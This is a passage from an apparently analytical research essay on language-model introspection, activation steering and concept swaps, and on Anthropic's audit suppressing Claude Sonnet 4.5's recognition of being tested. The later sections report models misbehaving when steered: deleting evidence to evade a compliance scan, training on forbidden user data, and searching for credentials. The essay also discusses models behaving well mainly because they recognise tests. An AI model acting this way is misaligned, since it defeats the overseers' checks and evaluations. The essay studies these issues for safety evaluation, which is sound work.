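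Sridharan compared margins directly in 14 open-weight models. One question asked whether the model had detected an injected thought, and others had obvious answers, such as "Is the Earth flat?" The comparison between them was

$$\text{score} = \Delta m_{\text{detection}} - \Delta m_{\text{factual}}$$

where $\Delta m$ is the change that the injection makes to the yes-minus-no margin. A model that noticed injections should have a clearly positive score. The average was 0.013, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.14 to 0.16. Individual models varied widely, with a score of +4.14 for a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters and −2.83 for one with 32 billion.

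Sridharan then reversed the questions. Injection lowered several models' confidence that the Earth is round, whereas a constant push toward yes would have raised it. Across both sets of questions, the starting margin largely predicted the change, with strongly negative margins rising and strongly positive ones falling. Sridharan concludes that injection mostly reduces confidence. The reversed detection question, "Was this a control trial?", gave more confusing results. For example, injection shifted a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model toward yes, the answer that means there had been no injection.

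Reduced confidence can't fully explain cases where yes answers become more common than no answers, because it can shrink the margin between them toward zero but can't reverse it. Sridharan's averages also combine seven depths in each network. A model that could detect injections at only one depth, as Opus 4.1 seems to, might have a low average even if it detected them well there. But the results show that a yes by itself is weak evidence of detection.

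### Whether the model can tell which concept it was

Sridharan also tests whether models have access to the content of an injected thought. Sridharan always asks the model whether it detected an injected thought about one concept, such as "oceans", but injects either that concept or a very different one, such as "masquerades". A model with access to the content should favour yes more strongly when the injected concept matches the one in the question. None of the 14 models showed a significant difference.

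Sridharan attributes models' success at naming the right concept in Lindsey's version of the task to concept leakage. The injected vector stays active while the model writes its reply, so if the concept is oceans, the vector makes "oceans" a likely next word after "the injected thought is about".

A different design removes this problem. *Latent Introspection* (2026) steered a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model early in the conversation and switched the vector off before the model began to answer. The injection remained in the intermediate results that the model stores for earlier tokens, where attention heads could read it, but it could not act directly on the words of the answer. One of the researchers, who writes as vgel, argued in reply to Sridharan that if the model still names the concept, it must have got the concept from those stored results.

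vgel, Vaněk and colleagues, in *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*, explain that the model almost always answered no to a plain question about injections, even though the injection moved its logits very slightly toward yes. With a more informative prompt, the detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Signs of detection were also clearer in the middle layers than in the last ones, as we might expect if later layers suppress the report.

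The injection changed the margin only slightly under the plain prompt but a lot under the informative prompt. A constant push toward yes would not explain this, because it would add the same amount under both. So the informative prompt seems to have made the model use information from the earlier injection. This is still a fairly modest ability. Attention heads routinely copy content from earlier tokens, and a model that finds "cat" in its stored results may be doing much the same thing as when it finds the word "cat" in its prompt.

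### Asking where the injection happened

Researchers can also ask the model which sentence received the injection, rather than whether an injection occurred. In *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025), a model identified the correct sentence 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. A general tendency to say yes would not help the model choose correctly, because every possible answer names a sentence.

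*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) uses single tokens instead. The researchers listed ten candidates, injected a concept at one, and asked the model which one it was. All three models tested did better than the 10% expected from guessing, even with the position labels shuffled. They did poorly when the researchers replaced a candidate with the concept word and injected nothing, so they were not just choosing the word that seemed out of place.

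Locating an injection needn't involve knowing what it was. The researchers set the size of each injection relative to the activation it was added to:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\lVert h \rVert\, v$$

Here $\lVert h \rVert$ is the length of the activation and $v$ has length one. If $v$ is perpendicular to $h$ and $\alpha$ is 1, the new activation is 41% longer than the old one. A model could in principle find the right position by comparing lengths, much as we can find the loudest of ten recordings without understanding any of them. These results are good evidence that models can detect a disturbance, but not that they can identify its content.

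Vector length can't be the only cue in Lindsey's experiment, however. Random vectors needed to be longer than concept vectors before Opus 4.1 reported anything, and even then it reported something in only 9 of 100 trials. The model was evidently more sensitive to some directions than to others.

### Unusual, but in what way?

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) tested a Qwen model and a Llama model on 821 concepts, injected at many layers and strengths. The models could often tell that something was unusual but not what it was, and they made up an answer, such as "apple". Detection stayed about as good when something interfered with naming, which fits Sridharan's finding that matched and mismatched concepts do equally well. "Apple" is probably a default guess, since it was also one of the two most common answers from a variant of Opus 4 that gave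 false alarms in Lindsey's study. Lederman and Mahowald's detection rates exclude garbled, off-topic and hallucinated replies, which strong injections often cause, so they cover only trials where the model could still answer sensibly.

Lindsey's definition allows a model to detect that its state is odd without representing the content of that state. But an auditor who asks a model what it is thinking wants to know the content, and the models in these experiments often invented it.

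Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question whether models detect anything specifically internal. They set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The report must depend on privileged access, meaning information not available from the input alone, and it must come from a second-order computation, which represents something about the model's own representations. They illustrate the difference with a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation exceeds a certain length. The rule has privileged access and could be very accurate, but it doesn't monitor the state in any interesting sense.

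In Lindsey's experiment, injection was the only unusual event, so a model that merely noticed something unusual would have scored as well as one that detected the injection itself. Singh and colleagues added trials with a different irregularity. Without changing the activations, they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept.

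When the only choices were "injection" and "no injection", Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reproduced Lindsey's main result, with few false alarms on ordinary trials. Llama detected injections substantially more often than Claude had. But both models frequently classified the altered prompts as injections. When the researchers added "the prompt was manipulated" as a third choice, Llama performed near chance and leaned toward reporting an injection, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also largely reproduced Lindsey's result but failed the version with three choices.

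The models' reports therefore did not track injection in particular. The models may still have had access to their internal states, since, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge, knowing a state and knowing its source are different abilities. A person can know that a tune is running through their head without knowing whether they heard it on the radio or remembered it. The confusion still matters for an auditor, because an odd prompt could lead a model to report tampering that never took place.

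Singh and colleagues also re-examined a study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues that bears more directly on belief. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues had given models false claims, such as that the capital of France is Rome, and used the models' activations to measure how strongly the stored answer competed with the false one. The models could partly predict these measurements, and injecting a vector for the false answer changed their predictions in the expected direction, as though they were reporting on their own beliefs. Singh and colleagues then trained simple classifiers on the input vectors for two words, such as "Paris" and "Rome", taken before the model had processed anything. The classifiers did at least as well as the models. For Gemma, one classifier correctly predicted the category for the stored answer 57% of the time, compared with 48% for the model. The model could have made its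 predictions from the words alone, perhaps from how common they are, without drawing on its beliefs.

### Removing the tendency to deny

Developers train assistants to deny having thoughts or feelings, so a model might detect an injection and still deny detecting it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang et al., 2026) tested this on Gemma 3 27B by ablating the direction that makes the model refuse requests.

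| | Ordinary model | Refusal direction ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Reports an injection when there is one | 10.8% | 63.8% |
| Reports it and names the concept | 4.6% | 24.1% |
| Reports an injection when there is none | 0% | 7.3% |

Kim and colleagues also weakened refusals, and their models then rated their own minds more highly, but nobody could tell whether the new ratings were more accurate. Here, accuracy can be checked because some trials had no injection. If an injection is as likely as not beforehand, a yes from the ablated model raises its probability to 90%, and a no lowers it to 28%. A no from the ordinary model lowers it only to 47%. The ablated model's answers are much more useful overall, although its yes is less conclusive than one from the ordinary model, which never gave a false alarm. Both models failed to identify the right concept in more than half of their correct detections.

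These rates don't rule out a constant push toward yes. Suppose that injecting a concept adds 3.1 to the margin and ablating the refusal direction adds 2.7. Starting from −5.2, the ordinary model would answer yes 0.5% of the time without an injection and 11% of the time with one. The ablated model would answer yes about 8% and 65% of the time. These figures are close to those in the table, and the calculation doesn't assume that ablation uncovered anything.

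Macar and colleagues have better evidence against the idea that injection simply pushes the model toward "yes". If a single "yes" direction were responsible, a vector and its opposite could not both lead to a yes, because one would push away from it. They took pairs of concepts that the ordinary model often detected, subtracted one vector from the other, and injected the difference in both directions. In 23.3% of pairs, both directions led the model to report an injection. Lindsey had also found that negative concept vectors could work about as well as positive ones.

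The researchers traced the effect to two groups of features. Gate features normally promote the answer "no". Other features, in the layers just after the injection, respond to disturbances in many directions and suppress the gates. Naming the concept depends on largely separate mechanisms in later layers. The two groups together look like an anomaly detector, which would explain why models so often detect an injection and then name the wrong concept. The finding provides some of the evidence about internal mechanisms that Singh and colleagues ask for, though it doesn't show that the model represents its own state as its own.

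Training as an assistant seems to matter more for this ability than learning to predict text. Before that training, Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. OLMo's developers published versions from each stage of training. The first version to report injections more often when there was one than when there wasn't had learned from pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Fine-tuning on the preferred replies alone did not produce this difference. The character the model played also mattered. When Macar and colleagues asked Gemma to write a scene about an AI reporting its internal state, it reported injections when there were none.

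### What outsiders can't yet test

The disagreement is partly about what counts as introspection. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues require a process that yields information about internal states more reliably than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation. A model that detects injections 20% of the time with no false alarms may qualify if the third party can see only the conversation. But a third party who can also read the activations might do far better with a simple probe that takes little computation, and the model would then fail. An auditor with access to the activations should probably prefer the probe.

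The evidence from open models is also inconsistent. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama-3.1-405B* reports no successes under Lindsey's strict criteria, even after a search over layers and strengths. A large model therefore doesn't necessarily have the ability.

Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, re-ran the existing experiments on a wide range of models and published the results in December, calling them "fairly messy". Shiller examined how accurate reports relate to a model's trained denials of having mental states, and how much of the evidence other explanations could account for. Shiller concludes that these factors can explain much of the apparent introspection and generally weaken the case for it, without settling the question. That seems right for reports that name a concept while its vector is active. The experiments on location, and those that switch the vector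 off before the model answers, are harder to dismiss and support at least a limited capacity to detect a disturbance.

Shiller also thinks that the most plausible candidates are closed models, which only their owners can test in this way. Open models have reproduced the basic pattern of some detections with few or no false alarms, so it is not specific to Claude. A success rate of about 20% at naming the right concept is not unique to Claude either. Opus 4 and 4.1 reached it without modification, but Gemma reached 24.1% after Macar and colleagues ablated its refusal direction. When they instead trained a single vector and added it to the model, its rate rose by 55 percentage points on concepts outside the training set, with no increase in false alarms. The evidence that an earlier injection affects whether a model accepts a prefilled word as its own still comes mainly from Claude, and Opus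 4 and 4.1 showed that effect most strongly. Singh and colleagues could not run their altered prompts on Opus 4.1 because nobody outside Anthropic can steer it. Shiller argues that researchers with that access now have to show that their models are different. For Opus 4.1, they could start by measuring margins on questions with matched starting points, injecting mismatched concepts, and adding trials in which only the prompt is unusual.

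## Reasoning and explanations after a choice or concept has been changed

Researchers can also test an intervention by changing one choice or concept and seeing what else changes, without asking the model about its internal state. If a steered statement expresses a belief, that belief should also affect the model's inferences and the reasons it gives. The inferences are much better evidence than the reasons, because models readily give reasons for choices that someone else forced on them.

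### Reasons for a steered choice

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, steered Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, two small models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Each prompt contained a request and usually some tools, and the model had to decide whether to call one. Probes predicted the decision from activations recorded before the model had written any reasoning, scoring above 0.9 in every case, where 0.5 is chance.

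The researchers used the same early activations to build a vector that steers the model toward calling a tool. They tested each steering direction on 100 new prompts where the unsteered model had made the opposite choice. The table shows how often the strongest steering changed the model's decision on the When2Call and BFCL benchmarks.

| Model and benchmark | From a tool call to no call | From no call to a tool call |
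|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A vector for an unrelated true-or-false decision changed none of the choices, so general disruption is an unlikely explanation.

In one example, the user asks for the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool sets the volume. Without steering, Qwen explains that it can't play songs. With steering, it also notes that the tool doesn't match the request, but it suggests the user may have meant the available function and sets the volume to 100.

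To find out how common such reasoning was, Esakkiraja and colleagues had GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare each steered response with the unsteered one. The judges chose among six categories, such as inventing support for an action, dismissing an acknowledged constraint, and deliberating at greater length. They judged every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. On When2Call, steering made Qwen call a tool in 62 cases, and the judges agreed on the category for 58. They found that Qwen had invented a fact, a default value or a user's intention in 53 of these, and had dismissed a constraint in the other five. When steering stopped Qwen from calling a tool, the judges mostly saw longer deliberation and agreed on no cases of invented support.

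The task may explain much of this difference. A tool call often needs specific values, and many of the prompts lacked them or offered no suitable tool, so a model steered into calling a tool had to make something up, which it wouldn't need to do to decline. The judges also knew which response was steered. A fairer test of steering's effect would compare these reasons with the ones unsteered models give when they call a tool by mistake.

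The vector stayed active throughout the response, so it could act on the reasoning directly as well as on the decision. The results therefore don't show that an early decision produced the reasoning that followed. But reasoning didn't reliably prevent the steering from working. Steering Qwen toward a tool call on When2Call worked 62% of the time when the model reasoned first and 29% when it didn't.

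Models also defend choices imposed on them without any change to their activations. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, reports a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 first stated its preferences on questions such as whether to improve animal welfare or keep food cheap. The researchers then wrote the start of its reply so that it chose the other option. Claude argued for that option 88% of the time. When the reply began with a factual error or with a preference that plainly didn't fit the person described, Claude argued for it only 3% of the time.

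We can use these figures to estimate how strong an explanation is as evidence. Suppose Claude would always argue for an option it really preferred. The likelihood ratio is then 1/0.88, and hearing the argument raises the probability of a real preference from 50% to 53%. On clear factual matters, the ratio is about 1/0.03, and the probability rises to 97%. The question of whether an office task is a test seems closer to a question of preference, because the details can usually support either answer. So if a steered model generates "This is a test" and then lists the suspicious details, the list adds little evidence that the model believes this.

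When a prefilled choice went against Claude's preference, the researchers' method for reading words from activations gave much more weight to "BUT" just after the choice than it did after the other kinds of prefill. However, the text that followed rarely contained an objection.

### Finding the J-space

That method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, starts from the fact that a small change to one activation affects the model's final activations at the same token and at every later one. The researchers measured these effects on a thousand prompts and averaged them:

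$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the final activation at the same or a later token. Multiplying $J_\ell$ by the unembedding matrix gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Adding the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely, on average, to write "spider" now or later. The averaging removes effects that depend on one prompt. The logit lens from the section on hidden secrets is the special case where $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix.

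The J-space consists of all the activations one can build by adding positive amounts of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. Each activation can use a different few, so the J-space isn't a fixed subspace. To split an activation, the researchers find the combination that best approximates it and treat the remainder as outside the J-space. The J-space part accounted for at most about 10% of the variance in the activations.

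The paper compares the J-space to the global workspace that some neuroscientists propose for the brain, a shared store whose contents many separate processes can use. The paper takes no position on whether Claude has experiences.

### Swapping one concept for another

To exchange two concepts, the researchers measure how much of each direction an activation contains and swap the amounts:

$$h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big), \qquad c = V^{+}h$$

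The columns of $V$ are the two directions, $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, $c$ holds the amount of each direction in the activation, and $\sigma$ swaps the two amounts. An activation with 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant" would end up with 1 of "spider" and 5 of "ant", and the rest of the activation would stay the same.

In one experiment, Claude silently chose a sport and then named it. When the researchers replaced the internal direction for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", Claude answered "rugby". This result alone is compatible with forcing, since the researchers had defined each direction by its tendency to make the model write a particular word.

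Questions that require silent reasoning are a better test. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Claude normally answers 8. After researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction, it answered 6. The "ant" direction promotes the word "ant", so the model still had to work out how many legs an ant has. Similar swaps produced the expected new answer on 70% of 50 such questions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and on 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

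The "ant" direction might still have contained a little of the answer "6", so the researchers also swapped the answers directly at different depths. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swapping the answers, by about 17% of the network's depth, as we would expect if later layers used the concept to work out the answer.

They also built representations of concepts by averaging activations, without using the J-lens, and split each one into a J-space part and a remainder. The table shows how often swapping each part put the new item among the five most likely answers when the model named its choice, and how often the swap made the new answer the most likely one on two-step questions.

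| What the researchers swapped | Naming a chosen item | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| J-space part | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the relevant J-space amounts held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The remainder held at least 85% of the variance in these representations but had much less effect. The naming result follows partly from the method, which selects directions for their effect on words. The result for two-step questions is less expected, and suggests that the model's silent reasoning mostly used the same part of the representation as its reports.

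One swap can also change the answers to several questions. When "France" was replaced by "China", Claude gave Beijing as the capital, Chinese as the language and Asia as the continent. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) points out that the edit would have changed at most one answer if Claude kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question. The same logic applied in the hidden-bit puzzle, where one edit had to give different results after different moves. Across countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when it was made at double strength. Failures were most common where the original concept was only weakly present.

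Herrmann and Levinstein require that a model use a belief-like representation, and these are good examples of such use. They are hard to explain as the intervention merely forcing Claude to output particular words. The evidence for what Claude was tracking before the intervention is still the word "spider", which the researchers read from the unaltered activations.

Changing a concept may also affect only some of the behaviour that depends on it. The researchers gave Claude eight passages, each in a language that the text never named. For a Spanish passage, they swapped "Spanish" for "French" at the tokens of the question. Claude then said the language was French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author who wrote in it. Yet it continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still noticed when someone had inserted a French sentence. Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes this as two routes for using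 the same fact, one for routine language processing and one for reports and flexible reasoning. The swap left the activations at the passage's own tokens unaltered, so Claude may have used those to continue in Spanish.

It is hard to say which language this altered model believes the passage is in. On Schwitzgebel's account there may be no single answer, as with Geraldine and her son. An auditor who checked only the model's statement and the conclusions it drew would have missed the conflict. Routine behaviour, such as how carefully the model copies the customer's address, would also be worth checking in a steered model that calls an office task a test.

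The model depends less on the J-space when it writes out its reasoning. When the researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each token, Claude's performance on school mathematics problems fell much less if it wrote out its steps than if it answered directly. Editing a concept may therefore matter less once the model has written that concept down. This would help explain why, in the grid experiment by Okcu and colleagues, adding one sentence changed decisions far more often than a steering vector did.

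Using a concept is also different from noticing that someone has replaced it. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace* (2026), a commentary on the study, distinguishes global availability, which makes information usable for flexible processing, from self-monitoring, which lets a system gather information about itself and use it in its reasoning. The swaps are evidence of global availability, but a model that answers "rugby" after a swap need not have registered that it first chose soccer.

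### Corrections partway through an answer

Models sometimes seem to notice that their output has gone wrong. McKenzie and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B answer 38 "explain how" questions while steering it toward unrelated features, and it sometimes corrected itself. In one case, a feature for body positions made it explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a much better explanation, though with a stray reference to a law of optics. It never restarted in this way in 7,892 trials without steering.

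The steered model might have corrected itself because it detected the steering or just because it read what it had written. The researchers tested this by taking the openings of answers that the steered model had later corrected and giving them to the unsteered model as the start of its own reply. The unsteered model restarted its answer in 7% to 13.5% of cases, while the steered model did so in 2% to 3% of cases in a matched comparison. About 95% of the unsteered model's corrections improved the answer, compared with about half of the steered model's. Off-topic text can therefore trigger a correction without steering, and steering makes a successful correction less likely.

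It is less clear how the model stays on topic afterwards, with the vector still active. McKenzie and colleagues scored the relevance of steered text, which averaged 8.7 with no opening, 30.4 after an on-topic opening from the unsteered model, and 54.5 after the model's own correction. Having recent on-topic text thus explains about half of the gain. The rest may arise because the words of the correction are a more effective reminder of the question, or because the correction engages some internal mechanism. There is some evidence for a mechanism, since ablating 26 features that distinguished on-topic from off-topic answers reduced restarts by a quarter, while ablating random features did not.

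Restarting is also easy to encourage. Telling Llama to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic raised the rate of restarts from 7.4% to 31.7%. Fine-tuning a smaller Llama on invented examples of self-correction made it restart more often, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed the same. So "wait, that's not right" is weak evidence that a model has recovered what it would have written without the intervention.

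A successful correction shows that the model kept enough information about the question to recognise an irrelevant answer. This is some evidence that steering had not replaced everything the model represented about the task. But it doesn't show that the model held a belief that contradicted the steered text, because the researchers chose features unrelated to the question. If a model were steered to say "This is a test" during an office task, the statement would be relevant, so the model could leave it uncorrected even if it took the task to be real. McKenzie and colleagues leave open how models respond to steering toward concepts related to honesty or evaluation.

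### Forced movements and induced beliefs in people

Brain surgery provides a clearer case of people believing they did something they had not done. In *Movement Intention After Parietal Cortex Stimulation in Humans*, Desmurget, Reilly and colleagues (2009) electrically stimulated the brains of seven patients who were awake during surgery. Stimulating parts of the parietal cortex, toward the back of the brain, gave patients a strong desire to move a limb or their lips. With a stronger current, they believed they had moved, although recordings showed no activity in their muscles. *Electrical stimulation produces feelings of free will* (Yong, 2009) quotes one patient as saying, "I moved my mouth. I talked. What did I say?"

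Stimulating the premotor cortex, further forward, had the opposite effect. Patients' mouths or limbs moved, and the patients firmly denied it.

Stimulation made the parietal patients believe they had acted when they had not. They are a real counterpart of the electro-fink, which creates the property under test. The premotor patients, who were made to act without believing they had, correspond to the grenade, which only mimics the property. The parietal patients presumably meant what they said, but nobody would infer that they had believed it before the surgeons switched on the current.

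The premotor result may involve more than forced output. In *Direct electrical stimulation of the premotor cortex shuts down awareness of voluntary actions* (2020), Fornia, Puglisi and colleagues stimulated a nearby region while patients deliberately turned a handle. The hand stopped, but in eight of nine trials with live reports, the patients indicated that the movement was going normally. When the researchers stopped the hand by stimulating a sensory area, patients always noticed. The researchers suggest that the premotor cortex helps compare intended with actual movements. If so, Desmurget's patients may have failed to notice their movements because they had not intended to move, or because the stimulation disrupted the comparison. Steering may likewise both produce a sentence and make the model less likely to correct it, as in Llama's case.

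The parietal result is also hard to interpret. *The biophysical bases of will-less behaviors* argues that the stronger current probably also activated connected areas. In *Illusory Sensation of Movement Induced by Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation*, magnetic pulses over a mostly different parietal area produced no sensation of movement, but they were also much shorter than the electrical stimulation.

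People also invent reasons for acts whose causes they don't know. Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux studied a patient whose brain hemispheres had been surgically disconnected. They showed a snowy scene to the right hemisphere and a chicken's foot to the left, which controlled speech. The patient's left hand, controlled by the right hemisphere, pointed to a shovel. When asked why, the patient said the shovel was for cleaning out the chicken shed. Qwen's reason for setting the volume to 100 similarly fits the choice without identifying its cause.

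The comparison with language models fails in several ways. The surgeons could check patients' reports of movement against muscle recordings, but a model's statement and its explanation are both text from the same network, often produced while the vector is still active. A model can also read its earlier output and build an explanation from it without any access to what caused the choice. Finally, we have good reason to think that patients have beliefs and usually report them sincerely, and whether models do is part of what is in dispute.

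A tool call is the closest thing a model has to a separate movement. Researchers could steer the model only while it chooses a tool, then remove the steering vector and the reasoning produced under it, and ask the model whether the tool suits the request. If steering had made the model call the volume control when asked to play a song, and the model now judged that tool unsuitable, the earlier call would look more like a forced movement than an act based on a lasting belief.

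## Audits that suppress a deployed model's recognition of being tested

Auditors of deployed models mostly run the reverse of the office experiment. They take a model that often says staged scenarios are tests, use a vector to suppress its representations of being tested, and check whether it behaves worse. If it does, the model may have behaved well only because it recognised the test, in which case its safety scores are too favourable. Alternatively, the vector may have made it behave worse for an unrelated reason.

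### The Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives the first detailed account of such an audit. The researchers first compared the final model with an earlier snapshot from training. On staged scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave, the features whose activity had grown most included "Fake or suspicious content" and "Fictional content and entities". For 100 of these scenarios, called synthetic honeypots, the researchers measured the features on the prompts alone. The model had not yet written anything at that point, so its own remarks about tests can't explain the growth on those prompts.

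They also exaggerated the difference between Sonnet 4.5 and its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, by sampling from the logits

$$z_{\text{amplified}} = z_{4.5} + \alpha\,(z_{4.5} - z_{4})$$

With this amplification, the model called scenarios tests more often, and often earlier in its replies. In one case it questioned a scenario that Sonnet 4.5 had taken at face value. Anthropic regards such cases as a hint that Sonnet 4.5 may represent scenarios as tests even when it is unlikely to say so. This evidence is fairly weak. Suppose the margin for calling a scenario a test was −6 in Sonnet 4 and −2 in Sonnet 4.5. With α = 1 the margin becomes +2, and the probability of the statement rises from 12% to 88%. The amplified output then shows which way training moved the model, although neither Sonnet 4 nor Sonnet 4.5 would usually have made the statement.

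For the main experiment, the researchers chose 14 vectors. Ten were sparse-autoencoder features, including the two above, and four came from pairs of prompts. In one pair, called Testing vs. Conversation, the first prompt described an AI undergoing testing through a simulated conversation and the second described an AI talking with a user. The researchers subtracted each vector at every token. They tuned the strengths by hand to get the largest effects they could without badly garbling the text, and excluded transcripts that were still garbled.

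| Scenarios | Voiced suspicion, unsteered | Misbehaviour, unsteered | Misbehaviour under suppression | Claude Sonnet 4, unsteered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic honeypots (100) | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the vector | About 11% |
| Research sabotage (50) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

In the honeypots, every vector made Sonnet 4.5 voice suspicion significantly less often. Most vectors produced misbehaviour in 0–5% of scenarios, and the most effective reached 8–9%. Ten random features, scaled to the same length as the tested features, reduced voiced suspicion less and produced no misbehaviour. If each random feature was run on all 100 scenarios, that makes about a thousand runs without misbehaviour, so general disruption of the model is unlikely to explain the 8–9% rate.

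The four vectors from prompt pairs varied in length, however, and the random features used as a control did not match those lengths. Random features also can't rule out a related concept as the explanation. To do that, auditors would need comparisons closer to those in STEERCHECK.

Without steering, the earlier snapshot voiced less suspicion than the final model and occasionally misbehaved. Suppression affected it more, reducing its voiced suspicion to zero under almost every vector and sometimes raising its misbehaviour on the honeypots above Sonnet 4's rate. Anthropic infers that recognising tests probably accounts for some of the improvement during training, but that the final model had also improved in other ways.

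However, the size of a steering effect is an unreliable measure of how much a snapshot relies on recognising tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compares successive training stages of the open model Olmo. Evaluation awareness was present after pre-training, grew during supervised fine-tuning and then stayed stable, while the effects of steering grew at every stage.

Anthropic also tried suppression in 50 longer audits, in which another model played out a scenario over several turns. Several vectors again reduced voiced suspicion and increased misbehaviour, and the strongest effects were much larger than those of random features. The model mostly became more willing to go along with harmful instructions, and did not start pursuing harmful aims of its own.

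### What else the vectors could have changed

A vector might combine recognition of tests with ethical conduct, so that subtracting it weakens both. Anthropic can't rule this out but considers it less likely, because neither the prompt pairs nor the texts that activate the features seem to be about good or bad behaviour. I find this only partly reassuring, because the feature "Fake or suspicious content" promotes the words "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious". In a scenario about falsified records, a model with this feature suppressed might be slower to recognise both the test and the fraud.

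Later work on Claude Mythos Preview shows that a feature can represent disapproval of a topic as well as the topic itself. Anthropic steered a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" in a case where the model was prone to search for credentials. Suppressing the feature led the model to do the task by ordinary means without ever considering the search. Moderately amplifying it also reduced searching, because the model more often refused the task as unsafe.

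The financial-crimes result is some evidence against bundling. Sonnet 4.5 rarely voiced suspicion there, so a vector that simply weakened its ethics could easily have caused misbehaviour, but none of the vectors did. However, those scenarios may just have been less tempting.

Suppressing a model's recognition of a test may also change its behavior by degrading its reasoning. In one honeypot, the model learns that a compliance scan may expose its own misconduct and that it could delete the evidence with no log of the deletion. Without steering, it refused emphatically and did not mention a test. With Testing vs. Conversation suppressed, it did its routine tasks and then deleted the files. Anthropic takes the change as suggestive evidence that unspoken recognition of the test had contributed to the refusal. But the steered model did not reason aloud about the deletion, although the unsteered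 model usually reasons aloud when it misbehaves. The steered model may have been carrying out every available action without thinking about the consequences.

Subtracting that vector pushes the model toward "having a conversation with a user", but in the honeypots the model is working from an automated message with no user present. The steered reply opens with "I'd be happy to help", so subtracting the vector may have put the model into the accommodating manner it uses in ordinary chats, whether or not it had recognised a test.

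Anthropic also suggests that thinking about a test may remind the model of its principles, which would improve its conduct without the model trying to impress the auditors. This may be true of some scenarios, but it doesn't fit one of the longer audits well. With "Fake or suspicious content" suppressed, the model trained on user data marked "DO NOT USE" and wrote that doing so violated the stated policy, so it didn't need a reminder of the rule.

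### Belief, cause and prediction

An auditor might draw three conclusions from the Sonnet 4.5 results, which support them to very different degrees: that the model believed it was being tested, that this belief caused its good behavior, and that its behavior under steering predicts its behavior in deployment.

For most of the honeypots, there is fairly good evidence that Sonnet 4.5 believed it was being tested, and nearly all of that evidence comes from the unsteered runs. The model called over 80% of the scenarios tests without any intervention, though some of these remarks are ambiguous. In one reply it wrote that the scenario "appears to be testing whether I will" delete audit evidence, and a person could describe a tempting bribe in the same way without thinking anyone had staged it. Suppression adds little evidence, because it shows that a vector affects whether the model says it is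 being tested, and random features affected that too.

The case is much weaker for scenarios in which the model never mentioned a test. Anthropic looked for natural evidence by sampling ten responses to each honeypot from the earlier snapshot. Among responses that did not mention a test, the activity of the four fakery-related features predicted misbehavior only slightly better than chance. Predictions from the prompts alone were weaker still.

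The data support the view that the belief caused some of the good conduct. Some vectors chosen for their connection with tests caused misbehaviour while random ones did not, and the same kind of feature had become more active as conduct improved. But even the most effective vector left conduct unchanged in over 90% of the honeypots. The belief's effect could be larger than 8–9%, since suppression may have left some recognition in place, or smaller, since the vectors may have done other things. The good conduct may also come from the model writing "this is a test", which then influences the rest of the reply, rather than from the recognition behind it. Anthropic notes that the trend in the longer audits fits either explanation.

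The null result on financial crimes is less informative than it looks about whether suppression causes misbehaviour. If suppression caused nine cases of misbehaviour among some 80 honeypots where the model was suspicious, the rate is about 11%. The model voiced suspicion in only 10% of the financial-crimes runs, so at that rate we would expect about one case per hundred runs, and seeing none is unsurprising. The unsteered financial-crimes result is more useful, because the model behaved well even in the 90% of runs where it voiced no suspicion.

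The steered model's behaviour provides very little support for predictions about deployment. Researchers designed the honeypots to tempt the model, and 8–9% is the highest figure from 14 vectors at strengths tuned for large effects, so it doesn't estimate how often users will see misbehaviour. Comparing the steered Sonnet 4.5 with the unsteered Sonnet 4 is also unfair, because Sonnet 4 may have recognised some tests too. It would be better to suppress the same kind of vector in both models. Anthropic acknowledges that even a perfect understanding of a model's behaviour in contrived tests probably wouldn't be enough, and calls for more realistic tests.

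### Suppression that leaves recognition in place

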